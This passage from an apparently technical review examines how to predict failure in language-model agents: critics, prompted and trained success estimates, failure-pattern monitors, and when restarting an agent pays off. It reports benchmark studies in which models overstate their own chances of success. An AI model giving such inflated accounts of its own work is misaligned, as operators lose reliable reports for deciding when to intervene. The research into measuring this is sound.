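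The mean serves the same purpose as the critic's estimate in PPO and is a rough estimate of the value at the start of the task. But the training program can calculate it only after all four attempts have finished, and no network learns to predict it. Every step of an attempt also gets the same score, so the calculation doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. A deployed agent usually tries a new task once, so there is no group to compare and no value estimate to monitor.

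### Why critics are hard to train over long tasks

Yu and colleagues explain that the small networks in older reinforcement learning could collect millions of steps quickly, which gave their critics plenty of data. A language model must write hundreds or thousands of words or word fragments for each step. In their tests, a fairly small model took three to six seconds per step. At that speed, a single copy would need 35 to 69 days to collect a million steps, as many as in the Hopper measurements described earlier. With less data, the critic's estimates are noisier, which often makes training unstable.

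ProAct's Monte-Carlo critic estimates the value of a game state without training a network. It plays the game many times from that state and averages the discounted rewards. It chooses moves at random because the language model would take too long to play, so the average estimates the value of random play rather than the model's own play. In 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, the critic can finish more than 1,000 of these playouts in under three seconds.

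The average therefore estimates the value of the random policy rather than the agent's. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, random moves rarely solve a level, so the estimate can be close to zero in a position that the agent would nearly always solve. The estimate may still rank moves well enough to help with training, but as an alarm it would flag positions that are hard for a random player. Computing it also requires a simulator that can restart from any state, which a deployed agent often doesn't have.

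Yu and colleagues report higher game scores with this critic than without it, but they didn't measure how far its estimates, or those of an ordinary critic, were from the agent's actual returns. In the game 2048, averaging 10 playouts made the agent worse than using no critic, while averaging 100 or 1,000 made it better. In Sokoban, 10 playouts worked better than 100 or 1,000. More playouts bring the average closer to the random player's true value, so in Sokoban a more accurate estimate of that value apparently didn't help the agent more.

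In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried PPO with a newly initialised critic on recorded runs from a simulated online shop. In both training runs, the agent failed to learn even the required answer format, while methods that compare attempts succeeded. This is evidence that a critic can make training harder, but it doesn't measure the critic's accuracy.

### Asking for a prediction

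When an agent has no critic, the obvious substitute is to ask a language model how likely the agent is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using three models and 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

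| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high, but the low AUROCs are the bigger problem because rescaling the estimates can't fix them. Estimates made before the attempt ranked the outcomes slightly better than those made afterwards, even though they were based on less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished code looks convincing whether or not it works. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences could be due to chance.

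Estimates made during the attempt most resemble a value alarm. Claude's estimates averaged 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. They fell on 97% of the tasks, and they fell further in attempts that succeeded (by 46 percentage points) than in those that failed (by 38). An alarm for falling estimates would have gone off in nearly every attempt, and one that required a larger fall might have singled out the successful attempts. Gemini's estimates became somewhat more useful as the attempt went on, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

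Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. With GPT, they fell by about the same amount for successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), so rescaling the estimates could have achieved the same result. With the other two models, they fell more for failures, but this could again be chance.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their own success. Every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, whereas the estimates in the other study usually fell. An operator therefore can't assume that a rising or falling estimate means the same thing for every model. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly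 rational given their estimates, so their poor choices came mainly from errors in those estimates. Including examples of past failures in the prompt made some models less overconfident, but not others.

The researchers got these predictions by prompting, not by fitting them to the returns of a particular policy, so none of them is a value estimate in the strict sense.

### Training confidence on the final outcome

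Hathidara trained an agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, to write a confidence from 0 to 100 after each action. The number should match the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, given everything up to that step. This makes it the closest to a critic's estimate of all the stated predictions in this section. The usual reward for each prediction is 1 minus its squared error, as in the Brier score, so the agent's average reward is highest when it writes the true chance.

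The first experiments used recorded runs from three simulated environments. The last column shows how well a predictor did using only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
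| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, this simple predictor beat the trained confidence. If long runs usually fail, as in the robot benchmark described earlier, the step number alone predicts failure. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and length could explain, the remainder still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5, so training added information. However, the runs came from the untrained agent, so the confidence described that agent's chances, not the newly trained agent's.

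In a second set of experiments, the agent trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, six per task. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and its success rate did not drop. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. Training only the answer format raised AUROC by 0.02, which could be chance.

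Most of this improvement came from recognising hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at easy tasks and 20% at hard ones, attempts both equally often, and always reports a confidence of 90 on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.85, but among attempts at the same task it is 0.5, because its confidence never changes. An operator could use this confidence to decide which tasks to give the agent, but not to detect that an attempt had gone wrong. Hathidara's agent did better than this in places, and its confidence gave some early signal in TextWorld, but distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task remained much harder than recognising difficult tasks.

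### Sorting attempts by prediction and outcome

*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's mistaken predictions to decide which attempts it should learn most from. After the agent acts, but before the result is graded, the program prompts the same model to predict whether the action will succeed. The model can answer success, failure or uncertain. Excluding the uncertain answers, the attempts fall into four groups according to their predicted and actual outcomes.

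The method multiplies an attempt's effect on training by 1 + α if the prediction was wrong. The default α of 1 doubles the effect. The table shows the rule applied to the four attempts at fixing a bug.

| Attempt | Prediction | Outcome | Group | Ordinary score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Success | Confident success | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Failure | Success | Underconfident success | +1 | +2 |
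| 3 | Success | Failure | Overconfident failure | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | Failure | Failure | Aware failure | −1 | −1 |

The training method does not directly reward the model for predicting correctly. Zhang and colleagues expect its predictions to improve anyway because the same network acts and predicts, but they present this as a motivation for the method, not a guarantee.

They first tested the method on science questions and tool-use tasks that take a single response. They added it to a form of training in which the model learns from a version of itself that has seen the feedback. The table gives the share of predicted successes that failed, averaged over the last five training steps. Two columns show controls, one giving extra weight to random attempts and the other to all failures.

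| Task | No extra weight | Random attempts | All failures | Wrong predictions (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.2% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| Tool use | 40.7% | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.6% |

Average accuracy rose by one point on the science questions and half a point on tool use. On the science questions, giving extra weight to all failures worked almost as well as using the predictions.

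These figures don't show that the agent learned to recognise its failures. Zhang and colleagues report that aware failures stayed rare throughout training on the science questions, so the agent seldom predicted failure. Overconfident failures probably became less common mainly because the agent failed less often. An alarm that went off when the agent predicted failure would have missed most failures, although the agent may have given an uncertain answer in some of them.

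The researchers also tested an assistant in conversations with a simulated user, where another model judged each response. With GRPO, giving extra weight to wrong predictions raised the assistant's average score by 7.2 points and the share of correct predictions from 83.5% to 87.8%. But when they set α to 2, the assistant predicted failure almost every time and was still right in 84.0% of cases. If success rates were similar in all three versions, the original 83.5% was no better than always predicting failure.

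The most common mistake was also different in conversations. With GRPO, about 14% of responses were underconfident successes, while overconfident failures made up only 4% to 5% across the training methods. On the single-response tasks, 3% of responses were underconfident successes and 34% were overconfident failures. An alarm based on these predictions would therefore err mostly by raising false alarms in conversations and by missing failures on single-response tasks.

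On the single-response tasks, the prediction resembles a Q-value because it concerns the expected reward after a given action, though it is one of three answers instead of a number. In the conversations, it covers only the judge's verdict on the current response, so it doesn't predict the return.

### A monitor that flagged nearly every run

An alarm can also be based on patterns in the agent's actions instead of on predictions. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each run to a sequence of action types, such as searching, editing and submitting. Their monitor flagged a run as failing mainly when the agent kept returning to the same types of action. In replays of recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program for fixing software, the monitor raised its alarm 32% of the way through on average. Its precision was 85.9%, and it caught 95.5% of the failures.

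However, 84.3% of all runs failed, so the lift, which is the precision divided by the overall failure rate, was only 1.02. An alarm would raise an operator's estimate of the risk of failure from 84.3% to 85.9%. The figures also imply that the monitor flagged about 94% of all runs, including 84% of the successful ones. Flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 score, 0.914 against 0.904, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

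A stricter threshold made the alarms more informative. At the strictest threshold tested, every flagged run failed, but the monitor caught only 11% of the failures. On other tasks, the lift was 1.27 for a simulated airline's customer service and 0.95 for a shop's, so the flagged runs in the shop failed less often than average.

### Whether restarting helps

Even an informative alarm is useful only if the operator can do something better than let the agent continue. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate how much an alarm improves the success rate if the operator responds by starting again from scratch with the remaining budget. Let q be the chance that the current attempt would succeed, p the chance that a fresh one would, τ the share of failures that the alarm catches and φ its false-alarm rate. The change in the success rate is

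$$G=(1-q)\,\tau\,p-q\,\phi\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts failures that the restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it turns into failures. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts would succeed, and the alarm catches 90% of the failures with a 10% false-alarm rate. The operator then restarts 45 attempts that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded.

| Chance that a fresh attempt succeeds | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Change |
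|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 36 | 1 | +35 |

The alarm is 90% accurate in every row, so its accuracy doesn't indicate whether using it would help. The formula assumes that monitoring has no overhead and that the outcomes of the first and fresh attempts are independent.

Restarting helps when p, the chance that a restarted run succeeds, is higher than the share of alarms that are false. For the SWE-agent monitor, that share is 14.1%. The agent normally succeeds on 15.7% of its runs, so even if every restart had a full budget, the gain would be only about 1.5 percentage points. The real gain would probably be smaller or negative, because a restarted agent has less budget left and failed runs are often on tasks where a second attempt would also fail.

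Deciding whether to restart an agent requires comparing its chance of success from the current state with its chance if it starts over with the remaining budget. A critic's estimate for the current state gives only the first. If that estimate is 20%, restarting could make sense for an agent that usually solves the task quickly, but not for one that usually needs the whole budget.

Jain and Vedam found a large difference of this kind between two models. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on seven bug-fixing tasks, five times each, with a limit of 30 calls to the model. From the recorded runs, they estimated the effect of restarting any attempt that hadn't succeeded after 16 calls. This rule depends only on the number of calls, so it tests neither a value estimate nor a trained monitor. Restarting would have raised Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%, with the whole gain coming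 from one unfinished run. It would have cut DeepSeek's from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successes came after the sixteenth call.

They later ran Luna on five harder tasks. All 25 attempts were still unfinished after 16 calls, and 24 failed. A restarted agent would have had only 14 calls left, and no attempt had succeeded that quickly. On these figures, restarting after even a perfect alarm would not have raised the success rate, though stopping the failing attempts early would have saved money.
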